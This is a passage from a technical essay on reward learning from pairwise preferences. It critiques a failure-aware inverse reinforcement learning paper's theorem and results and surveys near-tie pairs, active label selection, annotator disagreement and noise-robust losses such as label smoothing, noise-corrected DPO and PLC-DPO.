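| Two correct answers, the longer one chosen | 2 | +0.12 | none | −0.38 |

The first pair is a true tie, so any increase in the margin has to come from length or some other irrelevant feature. The failure term makes this worse, and the two-way loss slowly corrects it. If the labels on many such pairs favoured long and short answers equally often, the upward and downward pushes would balance at zero even under the failure-aware method. But annotators may prefer longer answers. In Patel and colleagues' experiments, the chosen text is always the one the model wrote after RLHF, so any incidental habit the model acquired is always labelled as preferred.

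The texts in the second pair differ in one word, a number that makes one answer wrong. Here the failure term works as intended, because the model can widen the margin only by learning to take the number into account. The two-way loss would teach it to ignore the number. This pair needs the opposite treatment from the first, but both have the same margin, so a rule based only on the margin can't treat both correctly.

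Comparing the texts helps somewhat, because tie training is most useful when two responses look different but are equally good, and most harmful when they look alike but one contains an error. MixDPO is a compromise between the two treatments. It would teach the model to say "ten" on the second pair, provided the label is correct. On the first pair, it would teach the model to imitate a longer answer but wouldn't explicitly train it to make the shorter one less likely.

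The error on the third pair is more serious than the one on the first, because the model strongly favours length. The failure-aware method doesn't flag the third pair, because the model's ranking matches the label. A developer looking for misclassified pairs or near-ties would miss it too. Finding it requires knowing that the answers are equally good.

Several independent labels per pair would make the choice less stark, because the margin that minimizes the Bradley–Terry loss would then depend on how far annotators agree. That margin is zero for an even split, as in tie training, and 2.2 for 90% agreement. With a single label, developers have to estimate agreement another way, for example by checking the answers to arithmetic or coding problems.

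Asking an annotator to examine a close pair more carefully may not help. Thornley and colleagues warn that spurious features corrupt judgements between near-equal responses especially easily. If the judge even slightly favours longer answers, training on its preferences can increase the weight on length. For pairs that nobody can check, a tie made by editing one response is safer than a tie found by comparing two responses, because the developer knows what changed.

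## Do failure constraints bring the learned reward closer to the true one?

Patel and colleagues prove that failure constraints shrink the feasible reward set, but not that the remaining rewards are closer to the true one. A constraint on a correctly labeled near-tie can exclude the true reward while keeping worse ones.

### What comparisons can identify

Two different rewards can fit the same data for two reasons. They may predict the same choices on every possible pair, in which case no data could tell them apart. Or they may disagree only on pairs missing from the dataset.

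In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out how much ambiguity about the reward remains even with unlimited data. They studied agents that take a sequence of actions, with people comparing segments of behaviour. Error-free comparisons reveal only how the segments rank, so they fit a reward and its double equally well. In some environments, they also fit rewards that enlarge some differences between segments and shrink others.

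Comparisons with errors can reveal more. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 73–27 split implies a margin of 1, and a 52–48 split implies a margin of 0.08. But as Skalse and colleagues stress, inferring margins this way requires unlimited data and errors of exactly the assumed form.

Some ambiguity is also harmless, such as a constant added to every reward for the same prompt. Missing pairs are a more serious problem for chat models. If the better answer in every training pair is also the longer one, a reward for quality and a reward for length fit the data equally well. Pairs whose better answer is shorter would distinguish them. The case for failure constraints depends on whether extra emphasis on existing pairs can also distinguish them.

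### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 1 uses a linear reward, θ · h(o). Each preference pair has a difference vector d = h(chosen) − h(rejected), so its reward margin is θ · d. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning requires θ · d ≥ 0 for every pair, and the feasible reward set F contains every θ that meets these constraints. According to Theorem 1, also requiring θ · d ≥ M on failures, with M > 0, makes this set strictly smaller.

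The appendix proves versions of this for both losses:

- **Max-margin.** Every pair must have a margin of at least M, and failures must have a larger margin, M_fail. Any θ that meets the stricter requirement also meets the weaker one, so the new set lies inside the old one.
- **Max-entropy.** This loss has no hard constraints, so the proof counts a reward as feasible if its total loss is at most some cutoff η. Training then either multiplies the loss on failures by a weight above 1 or lowers their temperature. If this never reduces the total loss, any reward that meets the cutoff under the new loss also met it under the old one.

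In the main text's version of the theorem, excluding one trivial reward is enough to make the new set strictly smaller. Setting θ to zero gives every response the same reward, which satisfies every ordinary constraint but no constraint that requires a positive margin. The theorem would therefore hold even if the failure constraints excluded nothing else of interest.

#### Rescaling meets any margin

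Without a limit on the size of θ, scaling up θ lets any reward that orders all the pairs correctly meet the max-margin constraints. Suppose a reward gives every failure a positive margin, the smallest of which is 0.08, and the constraints require 0.3. Multiplying θ by 3.75 raises the smallest margin to 0.3 and leaves the order of all responses unchanged, so the constraints exclude only the smaller-scale version of the same reward.

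Patel and colleagues note that the margin in max-margin learning is arbitrary and scales with θ. Their theorem sets no limit on θ, and the penalty in their algorithm applies only to the failure path. In practice, early stopping probably keeps θ from growing very large, so a stricter margin can change which reward the algorithm learns, though the change may not be an improvement.

#### The upweighting proof works for any pairs

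If failures get a weight w above 1, the new total loss exceeds the old one by

(w − 1) × (the sum of the ordinary losses on the failures).

This is never negative, so the feasible set shrinks, but only because the losses grow while the cutoff stays fixed. The same argument would work for the easiest tenth of the pairs or a random tenth, so the proof gives no reason to prefer failures. Even doubling the loss on every pair would shrink the set, although training would arrive at the same reward as before.

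#### The sharpening proof contains an error

The loss on a pair at temperature τ is log(1 + e^(−Δ/τ)). The proof assumes that lowering the temperature always raises this loss, but that is true only for negative margins. Halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 has these effects:

| Reward margin Δ | Loss at τ = 1 | Loss at τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.313 | 2.127 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.127 |

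Sharpening can therefore enlarge the feasible set. With one pair and a cutoff of 0.2, the ordinary loss requires a margin of at least 1.51, while the sharpened loss requires only 0.75.

The published algorithm avoids this problem because it adds the sharpened loss to the ordinary loss instead of replacing it. The total can then only rise, so the set shrinks. But this is the same argument as for upweighting, and it applies to any pairs.

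### A smaller set without the true reward

Even if the proof is correct, a smaller set may not contain the true reward. Suppose a reward has two features and true weights θ = (0.8, 0.6), which point at about 37°. The dataset has two correctly labeled pairs. The easy pair has difference vector (1, 0) and true margin 0.8. The other has difference vector (−0.5, 0.8) and true margin 0.08, so it is a near-tie even under the true reward.

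| Constraints | Feasible directions | Includes the true direction? |
|---|---|---|
| Easy pair only, margin at least 0 | −90° to 90° | Yes |
| Both pairs, margins at least 0 | 32° to 90° | Yes |
| Near-tie must reach 0.3, length of θ at most 1 | 50.5° to 90° | No |
| Near-tie must reach 0.3, no limit on length | Just above 32° to 90° | Yes |
| Near-tie with its label reversed | −90° to 32° | No |

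The second row is the best evidence that near-ties act like support vectors. Including the near-tie with an ordinary constraint cuts the range of directions from 180° to 58°. This is a good reason to keep such pairs, but the reduction doesn't require giving them extra emphasis.

If the length of θ is limited to 1, requiring a margin of 0.3 excludes the true reward, because the true margin is only 0.08. Without that limit, 3.75θ satisfies the constraint, which then rules out almost no directions. A reversed label excludes the true reward in either case, because multiplying a margin of 0.08 by a positive number cannot make it negative. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an annotator would choose the worse response in this pair 48% of the time.

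The paper's main text lists distance to the true reward among the measures that can't increase when the set shrinks, but the appendix covers only measures such as diameter and volume, which never grow when a set loses members. In the example, the length limit reduces ambiguity by narrowing the range of feasible directions from 58° to 39.5°. But it also increases error, since the closest feasible direction is now 14° from the truth instead of 0°, and the average distance over the range rises from about 25° to 33°.

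Upweighting can also rule out the true reward under the max-entropy loss. At length 1, the true reward has a total loss of 1.03 on the two pairs, and a wrong reward pointing at 60° has a loss of 0.97, so both are feasible with a cutoff of 2. Tripling the loss on the near-tie raises the true reward's loss to 2.33 but the wrong one's to only 1.96, so only the wrong reward remains feasible. The true reward's loss rises more because it correctly scores the two near-tied responses as almost equal.

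#### Distortion with unlimited labels

More labels would fix this example, because a near-even split would show that the true margin is small. But upweighting can distort the reward even with unlimited labels if the weight depends on which response each annotator chose. Suppose 73% of annotators prefer A to B, so the true margin is 1. Under the true reward, the labels for B look misclassified and the labels for A don't. A rule that doubles the loss on misclassified pairs therefore doubles only the labels for B, and training settles where

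0.73 σ(−Δ) = 2 × 0.27 σ(Δ).

The resulting margin is about 0.3 instead of 1. If the model is flexible enough to fit each pair separately, doubling the weight subtracts log 2, or 0.69, from every margin larger than that and reduces all smaller margins to zero, so preferences weaker than about 67–33 disappear. The rule treats minority labels as errors to correct, although their share of the labels is the evidence for the margin's size. Patel and colleagues reduce the extra weight during training, which should undo much of this distortion by the end, whereas a fixed weight would not.

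### The fidelity results

Since the theorem doesn't settle the question, the experiments matter more. Patel and colleagues measured the distance between learned and true rewards with STARC, which ignores differences of shift and scale. In the main text's formula, one subtracts the mean from each set of scores, divides by the sum of the absolute values, and adds up the absolute differences between the two sets. The result is 0 for rewards that match up to shift and scale, and 2 for exact opposites. These are the scores for the 410-million-parameter model:

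| Loss | How failures are flagged | STARC (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Max-margin | No extra emphasis | 0.686 ± 0.002 |
| Max-entropy | No extra emphasis | 0.709 ± 0.003 |
| Max-margin | True labels | 0.669 ± 0.007 |
| Max-entropy | True labels | 0.628 ± 0.016 |
| Max-margin | Reward margin | 0.850 ± 0.037 |
| Max-entropy | Reward margin | 0.822 ± 0.011 |

Flagging failures by their true labels brought the learned reward closer to the true one, while flagging them by reward margin moved it further away. As a rough guide, if both sets of scores followed bell curves, 0.709 would mean a correlation of about 0.75 with the true reward, and 0.822 a correlation of about 0.66.

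The paper's text contradicts this table. According to the text, the self-supervised version, which flags failures by margin, has the lowest STARC error, up to 24% below the baselines. In the table, the two self-supervised versions have the highest errors. The largest reduction is 11%, from 0.709 to 0.628, and the only 24% change is an increase, from 0.686 to 0.850. The text also reports less variation between random seeds, but STARC error varied more for all four failure-aware versions than for the baselines.

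The pattern may arise because true labels add information about which outputs are toxic, while the reward margin comes from the model itself and adds no outside evidence. Widening small margins may still improve classification, which depends only on which side of a threshold each output falls on. But it can distort the spacing between rewards, which STARC also measures. This would explain how the version with the best classification scores could have worse fidelity than either baseline.

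The scores are also somewhat uncertain because the appendix defines STARC differently, as the average squared error after rescaling and shifting the true reward to match the learned one. This error quadruples if the learned reward doubles in scale. If the experiments used this second formula, some of the apparent loss of fidelity may come only from larger margins. The results are poor evidence that flagging by margin recovers a more accurate reward, but they don't refute failure-aware training.

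Patel and colleagues varied the share of pairs that contrasted a toxic output with a harmless one, while keeping the total number of pairs fixed. Most of the other pairs contained two harmless outputs. The failure-aware method had no advantage when contrasting pairs were scarce, but with a moderate share of them it improved fastest and reached the lowest STARC error. However, the test measured this on the training data.

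Two harmless outputs are probably close to a true tie on toxicity, but a margin rule flags them as failures. The paper acknowledges that its margin rule may count ambiguity as error, and the mixture test suggests this matters in practice.

### How much a near-tie can teach

The best theoretical case for near-ties comes from Fisher information, a measure of how precisely data determine a model's parameters. In large samples, its inverse approximates the variance of the estimate. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, give the contribution of one pair in a linear Bradley–Terry model as

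p(1 − p) d dᵀ,

where p is the probability that an annotator chooses the first response and d is again the difference vector. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only 0.045 at a margin of 3. For the same difference vector, a label on an evenly matched pair is worth more than five times as much as a label on an easy one. In the analogy that Shen and colleagues use, a chess game between a world champion and a beginner says little about either player.

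The other factor, d dᵀ, can cancel this advantage. It scales with the square of the distance between the two representations, so a pair whose representations are a tenth as far apart contributes a hundredth as much, and a label on two nearly identical responses provides little information. A near-tie is most informative when the responses differ a lot in ways that balance, such as when one is more accurate and the other is clearer.

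Careless labeling also reduces the advantage. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) multiplies the reward difference by an attention factor β and shows that one label can carry at most β²/4 information about that difference. If annotators give close pairs half as much attention, a label on an exact tie carries only as much information as a label made with full attention on a pair with a margin of about 2.6.

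Even a careful label on a near-tie leaves it uncertain which response is better. At a true margin of 0.1, annotators choose the better response 52.5% of the time. A lead that small needs about 1,500 independent labels to fall outside the range that a fair coin gives 95% of the time. At a margin of 1, about 18 are enough. Labels on near-ties give the most information about the exact size of the margin, but its sign is much harder to determine, and most preference datasets have only one label per pair.

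Labeling a clearer example of the near-tie's trade-off is much more useful than putting extra weight on the near-tie itself. In the two-feature example, the near-tie has a difference vector of (−0.5, 0.8), which gives a boundary at 32°. A pair with a difference vector of (−5, 8) would give the same boundary, because the boundary depends only on the vector's direction. But this pair's true margin would be 0.8, so annotators would choose the better response 69% of the time instead of 52%, and each label would provide about 86 times as much Fisher information.

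Once the labels are collected, the ordinary loss already uses the information in them. If the Bradley–Terry model is correct and the sample is large, no other weighting gives a more precise estimate. Extra weight on some pairs can still help if the model is misspecified or badly optimised, but Fisher information is not evidence that it will.

### Choosing which pairs to label

Active learning tests this reasoning by letting an algorithm decide which pairs people should compare. Zhao and Jun (2026) make the strongest recent case for near-ties in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*. They argue that an algorithm should keep requesting labels for a pair until the confidence interval for its margin excludes zero. By this rule, a pair with a narrow interval around zero needs more labels, while a pair with a wide interval entirely above zero does not, because its order is already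 clear.

Their rule for allocating labels divides the uncertainty about each pair by the size of its true margin, so it prioritises the closest pairs. On real and synthetic data, their methods needed fewer labels than existing ones. This supports the idea that near-ties show where the reward is still uncertain, but the evidence comes from favourable conditions. The theory assumes that the model can represent the true reward and that every pair has a margin above zero. It also lets the algorithm request new labels for the same pair. The rule would fail on a true tie, since no number of labels could settle its order.

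#### When the best question teaches nothing

Research on robots shows how an algorithm can go wrong when it tries only to shrink the set of possible rewards. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) analysed volume removal, a popular method that chooses the question expected to eliminate the most candidate rewards. They proved that asking a person to compare two identical options is optimal by this criterion.

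The reason is that the method scores a question by the average probability a candidate reward gives to the answers people don't choose. With two identical options, every candidate gives each answer a probability of one half. Any answer then appears to remove half the total volume, the most the formula allows. But it halves every candidate's weight, so their relative plausibility doesn't change and the robot learns nothing.

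A less extreme case is a robot learning how fast to move, between 0 and 10 metres per second. With volume removal, it would ask the user to compare 4.9 with 5.1. A correct answer would halve the range, but the user can't tell the two speeds apart. The theorem of Patel and colleagues has a similar weakness, because it covers only how many rewards a constraint removes, not whether the label is reliable enough to remove the right ones.

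Bıyık and colleagues instead choose questions by information gain, which is

(the robot's uncertainty about the answer) − (the person's expected uncertainty when answering).

This favours questions on which the candidate rewards confidently disagree. Suppose a pair has a margin of 2 under one reward and −2 under another that is equally plausible. The average margin is zero, so the pair looks like a near-tie, but a label gives 0.47 bits of information about which reward is right. If the margins are 0.1 and −0.1, the average is also zero, but a label gives only 0.002 bits. A single reward model, like the one in failure-aware inverse reinforcement learning, can't distinguish these cases from the margin alone.

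In four simulated environments, choosing questions by information gain led to faster learning than volume removal and fewer wrong answers from simulated users. In a study with 15 people on two simulated tasks and 12 on a real robot, participants found the information-gain questions easier. On the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour produced by the rewards learned from those questions. These rewards were linear with few features, so the gains may not carry over to language models. The distinction between a model's uncertainty and a person's still applies there, because it depends only on how choices relate to rewards.

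#### Active selection against random choice

Results with neural networks are mixed. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained three reward models for simulated robots and Atari games, and asked people about the pairs on which the models disagreed most. They called this a "crude approximation" and found that in some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) tested a similar method on language reward models and found no benefit over random choice. Its ensemble was only slightly more accurate on pairs where the models agreed than on pairs where they disagreed, so disagreement was a poor measure of what the models had yet to learn.

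Shen and colleagues ran the most direct test of choosing near-ties in language data. They compared eight selection methods on three language models and two datasets, using an existing reward model in place of annotators. One method chose the pairs with predicted probabilities closest to 0.5. Another, D-optimal design, chose the batch with the largest determinant of the total Fisher information, which is larger when outcomes are uncertain and the differences between responses are varied. D-optimal design and a version of it that also counts earlier labels performed best and most consistently. They recommend pairs with moderate reward differences. This is good evidence that a small margin is useful but not sufficient as a selection rule.

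A later paper, *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), found almost no gain in win rates from active selection in online DPO, where the model being trained keeps generating new responses. Selection also made each round of labeling and training take about 20 times as long. These results have limited relevance to choosing near-ties, because the method did nearly the opposite: it chose uncertain prompts and then the pairs with the largest implicit reward margins. The clearest benefit of active selection was stability. With one small model and one judge, random selection lowered benchmark accuracy by almost 10 points on average, with large differences between runs, while active selection left it unchanged.

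Two papers from September 2026 suggest that whether active selection helps depends on the method used to estimate uncertainty. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, active selection beat random selection for three of five such methods. It failed for a method based on dropout, and the paper's own method only matched its random version. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* reports a clearer gain in a simulated human–robot system. Reaching a preference error of 10% took 958 comparisons with random questions, 563 with questions chosen by information gain, and 413 with a method called boundary lookahead. These totals don't show whether active selection helped on the test pairs with the smallest true reward gaps, which were left out because the researchers couldn't reliably estimate when the error on them reached 10%.

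#### Coverage of the missing differences

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, offer a better way to measure the ambiguity that comes from missing pairs. For any two candidate rewards, they divide the average squared disagreement on the compared pairs by the disagreement on the responses that matter at test time. The dataset's connectivity is the lowest of these ratios. If it is close to zero, two rewards can agree on almost all the training pairs and still differ on new responses.

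In a small synthetic experiment, Pukdee and colleagues varied how good the rejected responses were. Very easy and very hard rejected responses both gave low connectivity, and low connectivity went with poor accuracy. They also varied the scale of the true reward. When the true margins were very small, improving connectivity didn't help, because even small estimation errors reversed the order of the responses.

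They found a similar pattern in real data when they trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested every model on UltraFeedback. SHP had the smallest reward margins of the four but the best connectivity, and its model was 78.4% accurate. Two safety datasets had larger margins but much lower connectivity, and their models were 74.0% and 74.8% accurate. UltraFeedback's own training pairs had the largest margins and the second-best connectivity, and their model was 82.2% accurate. Four datasets can't establish a general rule, and UltraFeedback's training pairs had the advantage of matching the test data, but the results suggest that coverage matters as well as margin.

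For a linear reward, connectivity depends on the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of the difference vectors. That eigenvalue is zero if the responses in every pair match on some feature, or if quality and length always rise together in fixed proportion. It stays zero however much weight training puts on failures, so identifying the right reward requires pairs with new differences.

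## Are hard pairs wrongly labelled?

A negative reward margin shows only that the model scored the rejected answer above the preferred one. The egg pair could have a negative margin for three reasons. The annotator may have clicked on the wrong answer. People may prefer different answers; if the user hadn't asked for a firm yolk, some would prefer four minutes and others ten. Or the model may have learned something false about eggs.

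Only the third reason clearly supports upweighting. Extra weight reinforces the error when the label is wrong, and gives one person's judgment too much influence when people disagree about the pair.

### How mining collects wrong labels

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 preference pairs, 100 have wrong labels, and a reward model ranks 90% of the pairs correctly by their true quality. We assume for now that the model's errors are independent of the label errors.

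| | Model right about quality | Model wrong about quality |
|---|---|---|
| Label right | 810 pairs, agree | 90 pairs, disagree |
| Label wrong | 90 pairs, disagree | 10 pairs, agree |

The model appears to misclassify 180 pairs, but half of them have the wrong label. If training gives these 180 pairs ten times the usual weight, the total weight is 180 × 10 + 820 = 2,620, and wrong labels account for 90 × 10 + 10 = 910 of it. This raises their share from 10% to about 35%. The ordinary loss has a similar but milder effect. If the 180 pairs have margins of −1 and the others have margins of 1, wrong labels make up 19% of the total weight.

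The problem grows as the model improves, because its own mistakes become rarer while the wrong labels remain.

| Model accuracy | Apparent failures | Share of failures with wrong labels | Wrong labels' share of weight after tenfold upweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 340 | 21% | 18% |
| 90% | 180 | 50% | 35% |
| 98% | 116 | 84% | 48% |

This is a good reason to reduce the emphasis on failures during training, as Patel and colleagues do.

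The independence assumption is unrealistic. Under the Bradley–Terry model, annotators err most often on close pairs, and reward models probably do too. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) makes a similar assumption about labels that record which of two pairs has the stronger preference. One of its tests flips these labels more often when the two strengths are similar, which the paper calls more realistic than uniform noise.

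Shared errors change the numbers but not the main conclusion. Suppose the model and the labels are both wrong on 50 pairs instead of 10. The apparent failures fall to 100, and half of them have wrong labels. Each shared error removes one wrong label and one model mistake from the apparent failures, so the remaining wrong labels outnumber the remaining model mistakes whenever the model is more accurate than the labels. At 98% accuracy, shared errors increase the proportion of apparent failures that have wrong labels. If 15 of the model's 20 mistakes coincide with wrong labels, that proportion is 94%.

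The same 1,000 pairs show what a developer gains and loses by treating the 180 apparent failures in different ways.

| Treatment of the failures | Wrong labels left | Correct labels left that contradict the model |
|---|---|---|
| Keep them | 100 of 1,000 | 90 |
| Drop them | 10 of 820 | 0 |
| Reverse their labels | 100 of 1,000 | 0 |
| Recheck them without error | 10 of 1,000 | 90 |

Dropping the pairs that the model misranks removes wrong labels, but it also removes every pair that could correct the model. Reversing their labels replaces the annotators' choices with the model's rankings, which helps only if the model is more accurate than the annotators. Only rechecking the labels removes the wrong ones and keeps the useful pairs.

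### How often labels are wrong

Published agreement rates between annotators are low. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers, and 72.6% among OpenAI's labellers.

If all disagreement came from independent mistakes, two annotators who were each right with probability q would agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². An agreement rate of 63% would then mean that each is right about 75% of the time, and a rate of 72.6% would mean about 84%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts most real noise rates between 5% and 20%, a range that includes the 16% error rate in the second case but not the 25% in the first. If labels were right only 75% of the time, most apparent failures of an 80% accurate model would have wrong labels.

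In simulated robotics, researchers can check human labels against a known reward. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that human labels contradicted the reward in 60% and 55% of pairs in two datasets for a pen-handling task. Random clicking would give about 50%, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the 60%. The annotators were probably judging something the reward doesn't measure.

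*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimated label noise in chat data with Cleanlab, a program that uses a model's predictions to flag suspicious labels. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Humans and language models | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | Humans | 3.6% |
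| UltraFeedback | Language model | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | Humans | 39.0% |
| SHP | Humans | 47.8% |

The last two figures are too high to be error rates. A model could learn very little from SHP if almost half of its labels were wrong, but Pukdee and colleagues trained a reward model on SHP that ranked 78% of UltraFeedback test pairs correctly. Part of the excess may arise because Pan and colleagues score each response by itself, so a chosen response that is only the better of two poor ones can look mislabelled. Low rates don't prove that labels are good either, because a model can easily predict labels that reflect a judge's consistent bias.

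### Disagreement without error

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets with several annotators per pair, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. It counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless they all chose either a tie or only a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge.

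They then examined samples by hand and concluded that more than 75% of the disagreements involved legitimate differences, such as taste or an underspecified prompt. Length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. In one case, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two responses had 356 and 53 words. Factual mistakes and similar faults played a part in only 14% and 24% of cases, respectively. The samples were small, and the researchers agreed only moderately on how to classify them, but the result is good evidence against treating every minority label as noise.

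*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of annotator disagreement, separates systematic from random variation because a model can learn only the systematic kind. If experts consistently prefer short answers and beginners long ones, a model can learn both preferences if its input includes which group the user belongs to, but a model that gives each response a single reward can learn only an average.

A pair's reward margin is a poor guide to whether people disagree about it. Zhang and colleagues tested whether small margins identify pairs on which people's preferences strongly diverge. Their reward models and two large public ones had AUCs between 0.40 and 0.49, where 0.5 is chance. Reward models therefore tend to give contested pairs margins about as large as uncontested ones. If the recorded label is the minority's choice, a contested pair can look like a serious misclassification.

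Models that predict a spread of opinions for each response did better, at 0.58 to 0.65, but this is still too low to sort individual pairs reliably. A judge model wouldn't solve the problem either, because the one tested picked a winner about as often in diverging MultiPref pairs (74%) as in pairs on which annotators agreed (73%).

### Preference strength

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) give the most direct evidence that strongly misclassified pairs contain wrong labels, in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*. They trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the data in a different order, and defined a pair's preference strength as its average margin across the ten models. About 25% of the training pairs had a negative strength, even though the models had trained on those labels.

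To check the labels, they asked GPT-4 to relabel the validation set, then sorted it by preference strength into groups of 500.

| Group | Agreement between original labels and GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Highest preference strength | 95.6% |
| Strength near zero | 54.4% |
| Lowest preference strength | 16.4% |

GPT-4 therefore agreed with the reward models rather than the annotators on about 84% of the most misclassified pairs. In one such pair, a user asks how to study efficiently for a test. The chosen response is "That's a tough one," the rejected one is a paragraph of sensible advice, and the preference strength is −5.86. The label looks clearly wrong. GPT-4 may share some biases with reward models, such as favouring long answers, but it's hard to attribute such a large gap to bias alone.

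Wang and colleagues also trained a new reward model on each tenth of the training data. The models trained on the two tenths with the lowest strength did worse than chance on the validation set, and those trained on the next two were about 50% accurate. Reversing the labels in the lowest two tenths made them about as useful as normal data.

These training results are weaker evidence that the labels are wrong than they look, because the grouping almost guarantees them. The lowest group contains only pairs whose labels contradict the pattern that ten models learned from the whole dataset. Training on those labels alone teaches the opposite pattern, and reversing them restores the majority pattern, whether the labels are mistakes or sincere minority views.

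The tests on the full dataset avoid this problem. With the ordinary loss, validation accuracy peaked at around 4,500 steps and then fell, even on labels that GPT-4 had cleaned. When the researchers reversed the lowest tenth of the labels, accuracy stayed stable. They then used both reward models for RLHF and had GPT-4 Turbo compare the results on 100 harmful prompts and 100 ordinary requests for help. The model trained with the reversed-label reward model won 66 comparisons and lost 10 on the harmful prompts, but won 20 and lost 20 on the requests for help. The benefit may therefore depend on the kind of preference, and labels about harmlessness may be especially noisy in this dataset. In their earlier report, Wang and colleagues say that reversal works "provided that you can accurately identify noisy preference data".

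A gentler version uses the strength μ to set a soft target:

L = −[σ(μ) log σ(Δ) + σ(−μ) log σ(−Δ)].

The loss is lowest when Δ equals μ, so the new model learns to copy the average margin of the ten earlier ones. A pair with a strength of −2 gets a target probability of 0.12, which almost reverses its label, while a pair at zero becomes a tie. This handles many wrong labels without a cutoff, but it passes on any mistake the ten models share.

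Pan and colleagues look for wrong labels by comparing similar responses. Their method matches the model's predictions to the labels in the way that minimizes total mismatch, which increases with the distance between two texts and the difference between prediction and label. It matches only a fixed share of the data, which leaves out the examples with the most inconsistent labels. Pan and colleagues prove a tighter bound on the model's true error, but only for the examples the method keeps. If it drops correctly labelled hard examples, the bound doesn't cover the resulting mistakes.

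### Losses that allow for wrong labels

A developer who can't tell which labels are wrong can still change the loss for all of them. Label smoothing treats each label as wrong with a small probability α:

L = −(1 − α) log σ(Δ) − α log σ(−Δ).

The loss is lowest at a margin of log((1 − α)/α), which is 2.2 for α = 0.1, so training stops pushing the two rewards apart beyond that point.

Noise-corrected DPO, from *Provably Robust DPO* (2024), tries to recover the loss that correct labels would have given. Write ℓ(Δ) = −log σ(Δ) for the ordinary loss, and suppose every label is reversed with the same known probability ε. The corrected loss is

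L = [(1 − ε) ℓ(Δ) − ε ℓ(−Δ)] / (1 − 2ε).

Let Δ be the margin in favour of the truly better response. The label is correct with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise the loss is computed on −Δ. When we average over both cases, the ℓ(−Δ) terms cancel and ℓ(Δ) remains. At ε = 0.5 the denominator is zero, because the labels contain no information.

Since ℓ(−Δ) − ℓ(Δ) = Δ, smoothing subtracts α from every pair's weight in the gradient, while the correction adds ε/(1 − 2ε).

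| Reward margin Δ | Ordinary loss | Smoothing, α = 0.1 | Noise-corrected, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.08 |

Neither the correction nor smoothing singles out misclassified pairs for less weight. Under the correction, a pair with a margin of −3 counts about 6 times as much as a pair with a margin of 3, compared with 20 times in ordinary training. The ratio is lower because the correction gives easy pairs more weight, and it keeps pushing their margins up however large they get. Smoothing prevents very large margins but leaves misclassified pairs with most of their weight. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) shows that an extreme reversed pair also keeps a weight close to 1 under Dr. DPO, a variant of DPO designed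 for noisy data.

The correction also makes training less stable when labels are very noisy. From the formula in *Provably Robust DPO*, the variance that random label errors add to one pair's loss is

ε(1 − ε) Δ² / (1 − 2ε)².

This is 0.14Δ² at a noise rate of 10% and 6Δ² at 40%, so the correction is least reliable on the noisiest datasets.

#### Deciding pair by pair

Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, let the model's margins decide how to treat each label. Their method first standardises the margin as z = (Δ − mean)/(standard deviation), using running averages. It then divides the pair's weight among three losses:

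- the ordinary loss, which gets more weight when z is high;
- the loss with the label reversed, which gets more weight when z is low;
- a loss that pulls the margin towards zero, which gets more weight when z is close to zero.

Training starts with plain DPO and introduces the corrections gradually. Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, the method won 60.5% of comparisons with DPO on average, and the next-best method won 55.5%. An ablation on a 1.5-billion-parameter model supports reversing labels rather than only discounting them. The average win rate was 59.0% for the full method, 51.6% without reversal and 53.4% with discounting alone. Without the gradual start, it was 48.9%. This fits the calculation above, since a model early in training is too inaccurate to correct labels.

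However, the method seems to reverse many correct labels. When Cho and colleagues deliberately reversed 5% of the labels, the method assigned 27% of the total weight to reversal. Standardising the margin may be part of the reason. If the average margin is 1, a pair with a margin of 0.3 has a negative z and counts as evidence for reversal, even though the model's ranking matches the label.

When 20% of the labels were reversed, the reversal weight identified the reversed ones with an AUC of 0.73. As a rough guide, if the scores were normally distributed, about 42% of the labels in the fifth of pairs with the highest reversal weights would be reversed, so most of those pairs would still have their original labels. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the model's early mistakes could reinforce themselves. The win rates are encouraging, but they don't show that the method finds wrong labels accurately.

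### The same problem in boosting

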